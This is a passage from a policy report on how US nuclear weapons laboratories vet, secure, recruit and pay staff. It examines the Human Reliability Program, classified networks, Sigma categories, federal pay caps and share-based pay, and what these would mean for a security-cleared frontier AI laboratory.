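DOE applies a stricter regime, the Human Reliability Program, to people who handle, guard or transport nuclear explosives or large quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and to some others who could do exceptional damage. Members must hold a Q clearance and requalify every year. Supervisors report on members' behaviour, medical staff assess their physical and mental fitness, management reviews each case, and DOE security officials check the file. Members also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and those with nuclear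 explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a shift.

The programme assesses whether someone is fit for the job today, whereas a clearance is mainly a judgement about their past. A supervisor can remove a member from the job at once because of a bereavement, a new medication or strange behaviour, without accusing them of misconduct. The member may return when the problem has passed.

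The programme is meant to protect safety as much as secrecy. A physicist who designs warheads on a computer and never touches one may fall outside it, even though she has far more knowledge of value to a foreign government than a technician who moves plutonium parts. An equivalent programme for AI would have to cover people according to what they could copy.

### Secret and open work on one site

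Livermore's main site covers only about a square mile, and unclassified laser research and climate modelling go on within a short walk of weapons design. To keep the work separate, DOE divides each site into graded areas, with stricter controls closer to the most valuable assets.

The public may enter the outermost parts of a laboratory site, such as a visitor centre. Staff and approved visitors need a badge to enter property protection areas, where much of the unclassified work takes place. Limited areas hold classified documents and equipment. Guards or badge readers let in people with a suitable clearance, and anyone else needs an escort. Weapons quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium are kept further in, behind sensors and armed guards who search people entering and leaving.

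Inside a limited area, staff must lock unattended classified papers in approved safes. This would be tiresome for a team that works with classified material all day, so many teams use a vault-type room, which has a combination lock and an intrusion alarm. The team can leave its papers and computers out there overnight. Only people on the room's list may come and go freely, and phones must stay outside.

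Classified computers are also kept apart, on separate networks with no connection to the internet. Encrypted links join the classified networks of different sites. Los Alamos staff call their classified network "red" and their main unclassified one "yellow", and a weapons scientist typically uses both. Livermore even bought two supercomputers of the same design, El Capitan for classified weapons simulations and the smaller Tuolumne for unclassified science.

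People still have to move data between the networks. Bringing an unclassified file into the classified network is fairly simple, though staff must check it for malicious software. Taking a file out is harder because a trained reviewer has to confirm that it contains nothing classified. A chart that looks harmless may reveal something about a weapon when combined with published data. This review slows down scientists who want to publish.

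The laboratories pay particular attention to removable media because a single portable drive can hold more information than a room full of filing cabinets. After Los Alamos could not account for some classified disks in 2004, DOE pushed its sites to keep fewer of them and to replace classified desktop computers with machines that have no drives of their own. Custodians log the most sensitive media by serial number or barcode and take regular inventories. Technical staff also disable or block ports so that ordinary users cannot connect memory sticks. These controls are inconvenient, but they address the basic problem that a thief can copy digital secrets without removing the originals.

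### Need-to-know and the Sigma categories

Even someone with a Q clearance must have a need to know. In practice, the person who holds the information, or the manager who controls a network folder or vault-type room, decides whether a colleague's work requires access.

The people who decide whether a colleague needs to see secret material are busy, and they generally know and like the person asking. Good science also depends on talking to colleagues in other groups, and a manager who refuses too often will slow the project on which NNSA is grading the operator. The need-to-know rule very likely loosens in a team that has worked together for years. Network permissions help, since a scientist without access to a folder has to ask someone before reading it.

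DOE leaves less to local judgement for its most sensitive weapons data. It sorts this data into numbered Sigma categories, and a person needs specific approval for each category in addition to a Q clearance and a need to know.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Sigma 14 | Weaknesses that could let someone set off a US weapon without authorisation |
| Sigma 15 | The design and operation of the features that prevent unauthorised use |
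| Sigma 18 | Design information complete enough to help a country or group build a copy of a proven US weapon |
| Sigma 20 | Designs for crude or improvised nuclear devices |

Much weapons information falls outside these four categories, including much of the physics that designers use every day. The categories cover the information that would do the most harm in the hands of a terrorist or a new nuclear state. An engineer who designs a warhead's locking system needs Sigma 15 but may never need Sigma 18, so a theft by that engineer or a lost password would not expose everything.

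### What foreign nationals may do

The weapons laboratories also employ and host foreign scientists, mostly in unclassified research. A foreigner may visit for up to 30 days or take a longer assignment, such as a postdoctoral post. A laboratory employee acts as host, and the laboratory must approve the person, the subject and the buildings they will enter. Visitors from countries on DOE's sensitive list get additional checks, including counterintelligence checks. They may use unclassified computers with permission but not the classified networks, and they need special approval and an escort to enter a limited area.

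The Senate Intelligence Committee counted about 40,000 foreign citizens with access to the national laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. Many of these people were at civilian laboratories, which do mostly open research and have always recruited internationally.

The defence authorisation act of December 2024 then barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories and the warhead production plants. The ban took effect in April 2025 and does not apply to civilian laboratories such as Berkeley. DOE can make an exception if it certifies to Congress that the visit serves national security. Before the ban, a Chinese postdoc could do unclassified research at Livermore, subject to those checks.

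DOE also added South Korea, an American ally, to the lowest tier of its sensitive list, effective the same month. Cooperation is still allowed, but additional review is required before a South Korean scientist visits a laboratory or a laboratory employee travels to South Korea. American officials attributed the change to mishandling of sensitive information at laboratories rather than to a dispute with the South Korean government.

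Supporters of the statutory ban argue that an open area is a good place to meet cleared staff and learn who works on what. Opponents argue that the people it excludes had no authorised access to classified information anyway, and that some were very good scientists. Both points have merit, and the ban harms a weapons laboratory less than it would harm an AI company, because weapons design has been a citizens-only profession for decades, while many leading AI researchers in the United States are Chinese citizens.

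### Outsiders and insiders

Guarded areas and separate networks are the strongest controls against outsiders. A hacker in another country cannot reach a classified machine at Los Alamos over the internet, and a visitor cannot wander into a vault-type room. A foreign intelligence service therefore needs someone inside, or a way to smuggle in malicious software with equipment or data. The citizenship rule and the background investigation make it harder to plant that person, or to recruit them before they are hired.

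Those barriers do little to stop a cleared insider, whose badge opens the doors. Need-to-know, Sigma approvals and media controls limit how much an insider can take, even if nobody suspects them. Continuous vetting and the Human Reliability Program depend on the insider showing some sign of trouble. The laboratories also log and monitor activity on classified networks, which may catch someone who downloads files unrelated to their work.

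The hardest case is a scientist with a clean record who steals only secrets needed for his or her own work. The access rules would not stop the scientist from reading them, and anyone can carry a fact out in memory. The controls on drives and printers make it harder to take thousands of pages, which matters when the secret is a large body of data such as a weapons code.

Model weights are far too large to memorise, so controls on copying would be unusually effective. But weights are harder to divide than the secrets of a weapons laboratory, which can be split so that few people need a complete design, because a trained model is useful only with all or nearly all of its weights. Compartments would therefore have to limit who can administer the machines that hold the weights, and let other researchers use the model without being able to copy it.

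## How do the laboratories recruit and keep scientists?

Secure laboratories need capable people who will put up with vetting, locked rooms and a ban on phones, and on the whole NNSA's operators find enough of them. The best evidence is a GAO study from May 2024, which covered six operators at seven sites with about 55,000 employees. GAO analysed the operators' staffing records and interviewed their representatives and the NNSA officials who oversee them. The sites included warhead plants and the Nevada test site as well as Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and GAO did not give separate results for scientists.

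### Staffing, departures and job offers

Six of the seven sites set a planned number of staff each year. Between fiscal 2018 and 2022, each reached at least 93 percent of its plan every year, and most came close to 100 percent in most years. The seventh site tracked hires instead and beat its fiscal 2022 target by 15 percent.

These results are good, but the operators write the plans themselves and can revise them during the year when work or funding changes. An operator that expected to struggle to find plutonium chemists could plan for fewer. A site could also have 97 percent of its planned staff and still lack the dozen people a project depended on. Operators told GAO that some science and engineering posts were hard to fill, and four of the six said there were few candidates for critical jobs above entry level.

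Attrition, the share of employees who leave in a year, ranged from 5.3 percent to just over 12 percent. It fell at most sites in 2020, when the pandemic made people wary of changing jobs, and rose over the next two years as record numbers of Americans quit. NNSA let the operators raise pay in mid-2022, and attrition dropped to around 8 percent in 2023. It also fell in industry and government that year, so the pay rise probably explains only part of the drop. Retirements accounted for between a quarter and more than half of departures, so the attrition rates overstate how many people left for other jobs.

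The operators' rates were close to the federal government's and far below those GAO found for private industry. The table covers 2018 to 2023.

| Workforce | Yearly departures | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Six NNSA sites | 5.3% to just over 12% | Permanent and fixed-term staff |
| Seventh NNSA site | 3.6% to 10.1% | Same, by calendar year |
| One operator, with temporary staff added | About 25% | Temporary staff as well |
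| US manufacturing | 32% to 41% | Everyone, including seasonal workers |
| US professional and business services | 58% to 65% | Everyone, including seasonal workers |

The industry comparison is weak. Professional and business services includes temporary-employment agencies and cleaning firms as well as engineering companies. The industry figure also counts short-term workers, whom most of the operators leave out. When one operator included its temporary staff, its rate more than doubled. GAO acknowledged that no industry matches the weapons complex and used the category as a rough substitute. Engineers of similar age and training at technology companies would be a better comparison, but GAO did not have that comparison.

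Candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of the operators' job offers from 2018 to 2022. NNSA regards anything near 80 percent as good. Those who declined cited pay and benefits, location, or slow hiring. The rate excludes people who never applied or who gave up before receiving an offer. Some recruits move on rather than wait, according to ExchangeMonitor (2024), a trade publication on the weapons complex.

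### Growth without a workforce forecast

The laboratories have also grown quickly. Los Alamos director Thom Mason told a conference that his laboratory hired 2,500 people in 2023, about three times the number needed to replace normal departures, and added a net 5,000 in five years (Ambrose 2024, *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs*). Livermore grew by more than 3,000 over a similar period. The head of NNSA's local office expected Los Alamos to add at least 1,000 more people, according to NukeWatch's *Plan on LANL's path for next 15 years expected 'any day now'*.

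By October 2026, GAO put NNSA's contractor workforce at about 70,000. Much of the increase since the 2024 study probably comes from a change in what GAO counted. The earlier figure left out the Savannah River Site, which another DOE office then managed. A Department of Energy budget document (2025) attributes 13,000 extra people to a transfer.

NNSA still has no reliable estimate of how many scientists it will need, so a site can meet its staffing plan without anyone knowing whether the plan is large enough for the work. In July 2026 GAO reported that NNSA had asked its sites what extra science and engineering staff they would require over 20 years. Their estimates totaled $1.2 billion a year above existing budget plans, more than NNSA had expected to spend on staff, equipment and buildings combined. The laboratories had interpreted the question differently from one another, and some may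 have counted staff as research costs. NNSA officials judged the figures unreliable, left them out of the plan they finished in July 2024, and never completed the analysis. GAO recommended that they complete it, and NNSA has outlined steps in response.

### Students, postdocs and internal research money

No university teaches warhead design, so the laboratories have to train their own designers. Many start there as students. All six operators in GAO's study ran internships or fellowships, and one had raised the number of interns it hired permanently from fewer than 10 a year to more than 30. NNSA also runs a graduate fellowship with more than 60 places a year.

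The main scheme for computing is DOE's Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, which supports doctoral students who use supercomputers and requires them to spend 12 weeks at a national laboratory. DOE could double the programme without lowering its quality, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of NNSA's future computing needs.

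The laboratories recruit recent doctoral graduates through postdoctoral posts. A postdoc can spend a few years on unclassified research and publish it while the laboratory decides whether to offer a permanent job. This gives the laboratory time to assess someone before trusting them with secrets.

Much of the money for this work comes from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Each laboratory adds a charge to the work it does for the Department of Energy (DOE) and other customers, and spends the proceeds on research it chooses. According to DOE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), the Atomic Energy Commission began the practice partly to retain the best scientists and managers. The report also gives the latest spending.

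| Laboratory | LDRD spending, fiscal 2025 | Share of cost base | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | $176.8 million | 5.92% | 247 |
| Los Alamos | $227.3 million | 5.54% | 443 |
| Sandia | $265.4 million | 5.48% | 536 |

The three laboratories accounted for about two-thirds of LDRD spending at DOE's seventeen laboratories. At Los Alamos, the fund supported 63 percent of postdocs, according to the laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*. Scientists there propose their own exploratory projects, which typically get about $350,000 a year for three years.

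This freedom is limited. Exploratory projects received a quarter of the Los Alamos money, and more than half went to projects that senior managers had chosen or that had to fit the laboratory's strategy. DOE also reviews each project before work starts. Even so, a physicist who spends most of the week on a warhead programme has a reasonable chance of getting paid time to work on her own idea, which few employers offer.

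### Why people stay and why they leave

The laboratories offer scientists some things that are hard to find elsewhere. Livermore has the National Ignition Facility, the laser that first produced more fusion energy than it delivered to its target, and Sandia has the Z machine, which uses huge pulses of electricity to study matter under extreme conditions. Many scientists also believe in the mission. The National Academies recommended stressing mission and culture to computing specialists, because the laboratories cannot match what technology companies pay.

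However, the Ignition Facility is nearly 20 years old and the Z machine nearly 30, and both need major refurbishment. James Peery, Sandia's director in 2024, said the laboratory was running its plant for radiation-resistant chips "to failure". Construction has also lagged behind hiring. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, said there would not be enough offices if all her staff came in on the same day.

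The laboratories offer better job security than most technology companies, because the government will need warhead expertise as long as it has warheads, but jobs still depend on budgets. Sandia shed about 400 people in fiscal 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sandia lab director says earlier layoffs make further job losses unlikely* (2025). That was under 3 percent of its staff. Pensions probably do more to keep older employees than younger ones, because newer staff at Los Alamos do not get them.

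At Sandia, people leave disproportionately between their third and seventh years. Losing them then is expensive because the laboratory has already paid for their clearance and training, and they have become useful.

Location drives some scientists away. Los Alamos is a small, isolated town, and Mason said the thousands of new staff had trouble finding housing. Livermore is close to San Francisco, and new employees who are single may wait years to buy a home. In Albuquerque, where Sandia has its main site, Peery's staff complained about schools, crime and health care. Classified work cannot be done remotely, but some other jobs can, and by 2023 nearly 4,000 of Sandia's 14,000 employees had some form of remote work agreement.

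Operators also told GAO that limits on pay and slow federal approval of new benefits put them at a disadvantage. Neither GAO nor NNSA can say which of these complaints matters most, because NNSA does not collect the operators' exit surveys. GAO recommended in 2024 that NNSA work out what information it needed, and the recommendation was still open at GAO's last update in April 2025.

### AI and computing staff

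The laboratories have long struggled to recruit computing staff. ASCAC, a committee that advises DOE on computing research, reported in an older letter that most of the staffing gaps the larger laboratories described were in computing. The National Academies found that the problem is likely to grow. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of new US computer science PhD graduates who specialized in AI rose from about 14 to 23 percent, while the share in scientific computing, which weapons simulation depends on, fell. A growing proportion of these graduates are foreign citizens, who cannot get a Q clearance.

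Laboratories that want to use AI compete with companies for specialists. In interviews, human resources staff at the national laboratories told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that they lacked money for targeted recruiting in AI, quantum technology and fusion. GAO's figures do not separate AI staff from other employees, so it is hard to tell how many AI posts are vacant or how many people have left for AI companies.

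At least one of the people who left was senior. Jason Pruet, who was director of Los Alamos's National Security AI Office in March 2025 (Dickman, 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*), moved to OpenAI later that year. He kept ties with Los Alamos, which listed him as a guest scientist in November on Cook and Pruet's *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper about adapting the weapons laboratories to AI.

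At an OpenAI event in June 2026, Budil welcomed the movement of laboratory staff into private companies but added, "I need people to stay in my environment" (OpenAI, *Building the Future of AI*, 2026). She wanted staff to move back and forth between laboratories and companies, and said the current conflict-of-interest rules made this too difficult. Her remarks suggest that she was concerned about losing AI staff, though she gave no numbers.

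Two years earlier she had been less worried, saying that Livermore was in "quite a good place" on recruitment, partly because a downturn in the technology industry had reduced competition for skilled workers in the Bay Area. The laboratory's ability to hire programmers evidently depends on demand from nearby companies, and demand for AI researchers in 2026 is very strong.

### Would AI researchers accept similar terms?

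Tens of thousands of Americans at the weapons laboratories accept clearances and secrecy in return for interesting work and a steady job, but the staff of a frontier AI developer might not. Only Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear explosives in the United States, so a designer who is unhappy at one has only one other place in the country to do the same work. Much of what the designer knows is Restricted Data, which is useless in a job application elsewhere. Attrition among designers is low partly because they have few other places to use their skills.

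An AI researcher can join a competitor and do much the same work within weeks. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that leading researchers keep moving between companies despite very high pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. The national laboratories' own AI staff are therefore a better guide than their weapons physicists to whether a security-cleared AI laboratory could keep its researchers. The limited evidence about the AI staff is less encouraging than the evidence about the physicists.

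Some of the laboratories' problems would not carry over to a cleared AI laboratory, which could be in San Francisco, where many of the researchers already live. It could also offer far more computing power than a university or a start-up, much as Livermore offers a laser that nobody else has. That would attract researchers strongly if the laboratory had the largest machines in the country, but only weakly if several uncleared companies had machines just as large. If the same rules applied to every leading developer, researchers would have fewer places to go, although some could still move abroad, join a start-up or stop doing frontier research.

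A national security mission could also repel people. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a leader at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, although OpenAI said the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. One resignation doesn't show that many researchers would leave. But people who apply to Livermore know that it designs nuclear weapons, whereas many AI researchers joined a company that sold a chatbot. A new laboratory that recruited volunteers would have an easier time than an existing company that imposed clearances on its staff.

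NNSA can run its sites with 93 percent of their planned staff and lose 8 percent a year because it can usually train replacements. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, may depend on a few dozen researchers whom every competitor is trying to hire, and it could lose most of them while still meeting its overall staffing plan.

NNSA already asks operators which posts are hardest to fill, and by April 2025 it had created a standard template for workforce figures. If it published separate figures on departures and vacancies for AI jobs, they would help to show how well the contractor-run model works for recruiting and keeping people who have plenty of other offers.

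## What limits a laboratory scientist's pay?

When an AI company makes an offer to a Los Alamos computer scientist, the laboratory can try to match it, but the government might not reimburse the whole raise. A federal statute caps how much of one employee's pay the government will reimburse, and purchasing regulations exclude pay that depends on a share price from reimbursement. DOE must also approve each laboratory's salary scales and its yearly budget for raises.

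| Limit | Where it comes from | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation cap, about $695,000 per person in 2026 | Act of Congress | The head of an agency, for narrow groups of specialists; otherwise Congress |
| No reimbursement of pay tied to share prices | Federal purchasing regulations | The head of an agency, by approving a deviation |
| Approved pay scales and budgets for raises | DOE regulations and orders, and the laboratory's contract | DOE, mostly through its contracting officers |

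Which limit matters depends mostly on how much the scientist earns. A physicist earning $190,000 is far below the cap, and her next raise depends on the budget that DOE approves. An AI researcher paid $3 million a year in equal instalments would reach the cap before the end of March.

### What scientists and directors earn

California requires employers to print a pay range in job advertisements, so Livermore's salaries are fairly easy to find. In recent years it has advertised roughly $140,000 to $230,000 a year for experienced scientists and engineers, depending on grade. Postdocs at the weapons laboratories earn around $100,000 or somewhat more. A federal scientist on the ordinary civil-service scale could earn at most about $195,000 in 2025, so a senior Livermore scientist can earn more. The wartime Army intended this when it hired a university.

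Laboratory directors earn several times as much as scientists. The director of Los Alamos reportedly received more than $1 million in 2012, roughly three times the director's pay in 2005, the last full year in which the University of California ran the laboratory alone. The 2012 pay exceeded the government's reimbursement cap for executives at the time. The figure is old, but it suggests that an operator will pay above the cap for one or two people it considers important enough.

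### Approved scales and yearly raises

The operator normally decides what each employee earns, within the pay scales and total budgets for raises that DOE has approved. This rule comes from *Compensation for personal services* in the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation, the department's supplement to the general purchasing rules. The contracting officer also sets a pay threshold for each contract. If DOE reimburses at least half of a person's pay, the operator needs that officer's approval to pay the person more than the threshold.

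DOE calls the yearly budget for raises a Compensation Increase Plan. The operator compares its salaries with those for similar jobs in approved salary surveys and asks for enough money to keep up. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Advance Understandings on Human Resources*, an appendix to the laboratory's contract, requires the plan 90 days before the fiscal year starts in October. Berkeley aims to pay "on-market-on-average", and it compares its pay with the market as of 1 April, halfway through the fiscal year. A raise in the last weeks of the fiscal year may therefore depend on a forecast made about 15 months earlier. This delay is tolerable for accountants and most physicists, but AI salaries can change a great deal in that time.

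DOE's head of contractor personnel policy sends guidance on these plans to the department's contracting officers. In *Approval Procedures for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025*, Gonzalez (2024) told them to expect raises of about 3.8 percent, the increase forecast in a national survey. Officers who received larger requests could ask Deloitte, DOE's consultant, for help analysing them. The guidance went to offices that oversee DOE's science, cleanup and energy sites. NNSA has its own staff for this work, but its plans use the same kind of survey data.

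Suppose a laboratory pays its software engineers $171,000 and the surveys show that comparable employers pay $180,000. If market pay rises by 3.8 percent, the laboratory must raise its engineers' pay by about 9 percent to catch up. DOE can approve a raise that large, and an operator may aim above the middle of the market for jobs it has classified as critical skills. But the money comes out of the laboratory's operating budget, so a larger raise for engineers leaves less for everything else.

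The comparison also works badly for AI jobs. Officials usually compare base pay and benefits separately, which leaves out the shares that make up much of an AI researcher's income. Gonzalez also pointed out that the federal test of reasonable pay does not include departures or rejected job offers. DOE managers may consider them when deciding what a laboratory's mission requires, but a laboratory losing its AI staff must still use market data to show that its salaries are too low.

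Laboratories have some freedom in setting individual salaries. At Berkeley, the laboratory director must approve raises totaling more than 25 percent in one year, and the laboratory reports those above 15 percent to the contracting officer annually. Berkeley could therefore raise a programmer's salary from $200,000 to $250,000 without asking the government first, provided she stayed below the approval threshold and the money was in the budget.

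Bonuses are small. Until January 2025, Triad could spend no more than 2 percent of total base salaries on its incentive pay plan at Los Alamos, according to a contract change published by the Department of Energy (2025). If the average salary were $130,000, an equal split would give each employee at most $2,600. DOE revised the clause in January 2025. Operators can also ask DOE to approve one-off recruitment or retention bonuses separately.

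### Waiting for approval

Operators usually need NNSA's approval to change pay or benefits for their whole workforce. Three of the six operators in GAO's *Improvements Needed for Overseeing Contractor Workforce Recruitment and Retention Efforts* (2024) said the process took too long, and one operator's representative put the wait at three to six months. NNSA officials said they tried to decide within 60 days.

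Both accounts may be accurate. NNSA starts counting review time when it receives the official request, and operators sometimes submit drafts and discuss them with officials before that. NNSA did not formally track how long reviews took, so it could not settle the question. The branch that handles the requests was short of staff, and as many as nine other officials or offices might have to review each request. The branch processed 39 requests in fiscal 2022, in addition to the regular pay and benefits plans.

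Some of NNSA's caution is understandable. When one site asked to add paid paternity leave, NNSA had to consider the cost if every other site asked for the same. But an operator's competitors do not have to wait for NNSA's approval, and an AI company can improve an offer on the day it learns that a candidate has another one.

The government can also stop raises altogether. It froze federal civil servants' pay from 2011, and Energy Secretary Steven Chu applied a two-year freeze to the contractor employees who run DOE's sites, although they were not civil servants. The reasons were political and did not reflect any change in the difficulty or value of the work. Staff at a cleared AI laboratory could face a similar freeze if the government reimbursed the laboratory's payroll.

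DOE is revising the rules. In July 2026 it replaced its 2020 order on contractor personnel with *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs*, and the contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, lists the new order. According to ExecutiveGov's *Chris Wright Reforms DOE Permitting Rules for National Labs*, the energy secretary has also ordered changes to the standard contract clause on pay and benefits. It is too soon to tell whether operators will get faster answers.

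### The compensation cap

The cap matters to only a few people at a weapons laboratory, but it would affect much of the senior research staff at a frontier AI developer. Congress set it at $487,000 a year in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013, for contracts awarded on or after 24 June 2014. It applies to employees of every federal agency's contractors and subcontractors. In reply to a public comment on the new rule, the government said that nonprofit organisations are not exempt (Federal Register, 2016).

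The cap rises each year with the Employment Cost Index, a government measure of what employers spend on pay and benefits. Officials increase the cap by the index's percentage change over the 12 months to September, then round to the nearest thousand dollars. The 2025 cap is $671,000, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* and an alert to federal auditors from Hahn, an official at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA).

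The audit agency usually announces the next compensation cap in December, but it had not announced the 2026 cap by early January. *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* (Shire and Buchanan, 2026) therefore calculated it for the clients of the authors' consulting firm. The index rose from 167.0 to 172.905, which gives a cap of $694,726, or $695,000 after rounding. The official figure could differ slightly if the government rounded the index differently.

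The cap rose by 38 percent between 2014 and 2025. It is tied to an index of pay for civilian workers in general, including cashiers and nurses, so a sudden rise in AI researchers' pay will barely change it.

The cap covers salary, bonuses, deferred compensation and the employer's contributions to retirement savings accounts. It excludes health insurance and, generally, contributions to a traditional pension. An employee with a $640,000 salary and a $60,000 employer contribution to her retirement savings account would be $5,000 over the 2026 limit. The operator may still pay her the full amount, but it cannot charge the extra $5,000 to the government, either directly or through overheads.

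Pay below the cap must also be reasonable for the job. Under *Compensation for personal services*, the section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that contains the cap, officials may compare an employee's pay with that at firms of similar size in the same industry and region. An AI laboratory in San Francisco might find this test quite easy to pass, because its competitors pay so much.

Before the 2013 law, the cap in DOE's contracts covered only senior executives and stood at more than $950,000 for 2012. With that law, Congress cut the amount by about half and extended the cap to everyone.

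The older rule may still apply at some laboratories. Livermore's contract dates from 2007 and Berkeley's from 2005, so under the regulation's wording their statutory cap covers only the five best-paid managers at each home office or business segment. NNSA may have adopted the newer cap, which also covers scientists, when it extended the Livermore contract, but few Livermore scientists earn enough to be affected. Los Alamos and Sandia have later contracts and come under the newer cap, as would a new contract for a cleared AI laboratory.

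### Shares and options

An AI company typically pays its researchers partly in shares, or in options to buy shares later at a fixed price. The employees gain if the company grows, and the company saves cash. The government will not reimburse a contractor for pay whose value depends on changes in a share price. The rule covers options, phantom stock (a cash payment that follows the share price), and any payment based on dividends.

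A company cannot avoid the rule by buying out its employees' options with cash, because a payment in place of an unallowable option is also unallowable. This would be a problem for an existing AI company whose staff already held options when it became a government contractor, but not for a new laboratory that paid cash from the start.

The government will, however, reimburse contractors for actual shares, subject to the cap and the test of reasonableness, according to *Bonuses and Incentive Compensation*, a chapter of DCAA's guide for auditors. It values the shares at their market price on the first date when the number of shares is known. If an employee received $200,000 of shares and they later tripled in value, she would keep the gain and the government would pay only the original $200,000. DCAA says contractors do not commonly pay people this way.

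Most weapons laboratories could not offer their staff shares. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, is owned by two universities and a nonprofit, none of which has shares to give. Sandia's operator could in principle give its staff shares in its parent, Honeywell, but a Sandia engineer's work has almost no effect on Honeywell's share price. One laboratory operator told GAO that it could compete with private employers on base salary but not on total pay, because those employers offered bonuses and stock options.

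### A researcher on $3 million

If an AI researcher earns a $500,000 salary, a $300,000 bonus and $2.2 million a year in shares, the government would reimburse $695,000, the amount of the cap. The operator would have to pay the other $2,305,000 itself. Replacing the shares with options would not change this, because her salary and bonus alone come to $800,000, already above the cap.

The form of pay matters more for someone who earns less. The table compares four people under the 2026 cap, ignoring retirement contributions and assuming that DOE approves the salaries as reasonable.

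| Employee | Salary and bonus | Shares or options | Government pays | Operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced laboratory scientist | $200,000 | None | $200,000 | $0 |
| AI engineer with options | $400,000 | $300,000 in options | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| AI engineer with shares | $400,000 | $300,000 in shares | $695,000 | $5,000 |
| Senior AI researcher | $800,000 | $2,200,000 in either | $695,000 | $2,305,000 |

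Paying 300 researchers $3 million each would cost $900 million a year. The government would reimburse $208.5 million, and the operator would have to pay the other $691.5 million, about a third of what NNSA expected all the work at Los Alamos to cost in fiscal 2021. Triad's whole fee for running Los Alamos that year was $43.2 million, enough to cover the unreimbursed pay of only 18 of the 300 researchers.

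The example depends on the pay package, which is high but plausible. Visa filings from 2025 show base salaries above $500,000 for some technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share-based pay reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, including non-researchers. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years. A $100 million package spread over four years would come to $25 million a year, and the cap would cover less than 3 percent of that.

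Companies rarely publish what individuals earn, and the largest offers probably get the most press coverage. Pay may also have changed since 2025, although Axios still described very high packages in 2026. If the 300 averaged $1.5 million instead of $3 million, the yearly gap would be $241.5 million, still more than five times Triad's fee.

### Could the head of an agency make an exception?

The 2013 law lets an agency head exempt scientists, engineers or other specialists from the cap. The exemption must be "narrowly targeted", and the agency head must find that the government needs it to keep access to their skills. He or she must also consider each person's duties and how much public money each would receive. The Energy Secretary could probably make that finding for a few dozen AI researchers. The law sets no maximum number, but an exemption covering most of a laboratory's research staff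 would be harder to call narrow.

It is unclear whether any agency has ever used the exception. The law requires the White House budget office to report to Congress on exemptions in force, and agencies gather the information each year. The Department of the Navy's reporting form, *DOD Waivers of the Contractor Employee Compensation Cap*, includes a standard sentence for offices that have granted none. An office that has granted one must list the reimbursed pay of each employee in the exempt job. A blank form is weak evidence of whether any exemptions have been granted, but it does show how much an agency would have to explain if it granted one.

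The Energy Secretary, who earns about $250,000, would have to justify to Congress paying hundreds of contractor employees $3 million each, and weapons designers on $200,000 might ask why their skills were worth so much less. But Congress wrote the exception for this kind of shortage, and a government that believed AI secrets were vital to national security might accept the political embarrassment.

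An exemption from the cap would not lift the bar on reimbursing options, because that bar is in the purchasing regulations, not the law that set the cap. Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025), a law firm's copy of the regulations as rewritten in 2025, shows that the head of a civilian agency can approve individual deviations from the cost rules. A laboratory normally runs under one main contract, so a single deviation might be enough to lift the bar. Options that became allowable would presumably count towards the cap, so the Secretary would probably have to grant both the deviation and the exemption for the government to reimburse a large option package.

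It would be simpler to exempt the researchers from the cap and pay them in cash. But the government would have to pay the whole $900 million a year in the example, whereas companies save money by paying in shares. Researchers might also reject the terms because cash, unlike shares, does not offer the chance of a fortune if the company succeeds.

### Could the operator pay the difference?

The cap does not prevent an operator from paying its researchers more out of its own money. A 2014 Department of Energy (DOE) letter to its contracting officers, *Benchmark Compensation Amount for Individual Executive Salary Actions*, makes the same point about executives. DOE might supervise individual salaries less under such an arrangement, because its regulation requires approval of pay above the contract's threshold only when DOE reimburses at least half of it. DOE would reimburse about 23 percent of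 the $3 million package, so this rule would not require approval, although another clause in the contract might.

An operator would need a reason to cover the difference. Triad could not afford it, and its owners have no reason to subsidise the government's researchers. A large AI company might be able to pay $691.5 million a year from its other business, but it would want something in return. If the government had unlimited rights in the resulting models and the laboratory could not compete for commercial work, the company could not easily sell the research it was paying for. It might accept this for early access to government computing power or influence over policy, but a public laboratory that depended on such a subsidy would be vulnerable whenever the company had a bad year.

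### Staff on loan

A company could lend researchers to a government laboratory while they stayed on its payroll and kept their shares. If the laboratory reimbursed their pay through a subcontract, the cap would still apply, because it covers subcontractors' employees. Auditors generally apply the cap before dividing a person's pay between contracts. If a researcher on $3 million spent a fifth of the year at the laboratory, the government would therefore pay at most $139,000 for that time, and the company would pay the remaining $461,000 or more.

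This could work for a small number of people. Lending ten such researchers full time would cost the company about $23 million a year beyond what the government reimbursed, which a large AI company that wants good relations with Washington could afford. Lending 300 would cost the same as operating the laboratory and paying the difference. The researchers would also hold shares in a company whose products the laboratory might buy, so DOE would have to keep them out of those purchasing decisions. They would need clearances, and would take what they had learned back to the company.

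The government could avoid the question of salaries by buying the company's work at a fixed price. The cost rules apply to a fixed-price contract only when officials analyse the contractor's costs or a clause in the contract requires it. A commenter quoted in the Federal Register's notice of the final rule on the cap worried that some of these contracts would escape it, but the government left its position unchanged. An agency that buys access to a commercial AI model normally has no reason to examine what the model's developers earn. The government could use the model under such a contract, but the researchers would still work for the company, and the government would have only the control over their secrets that it had negotiated.

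### Changing the law

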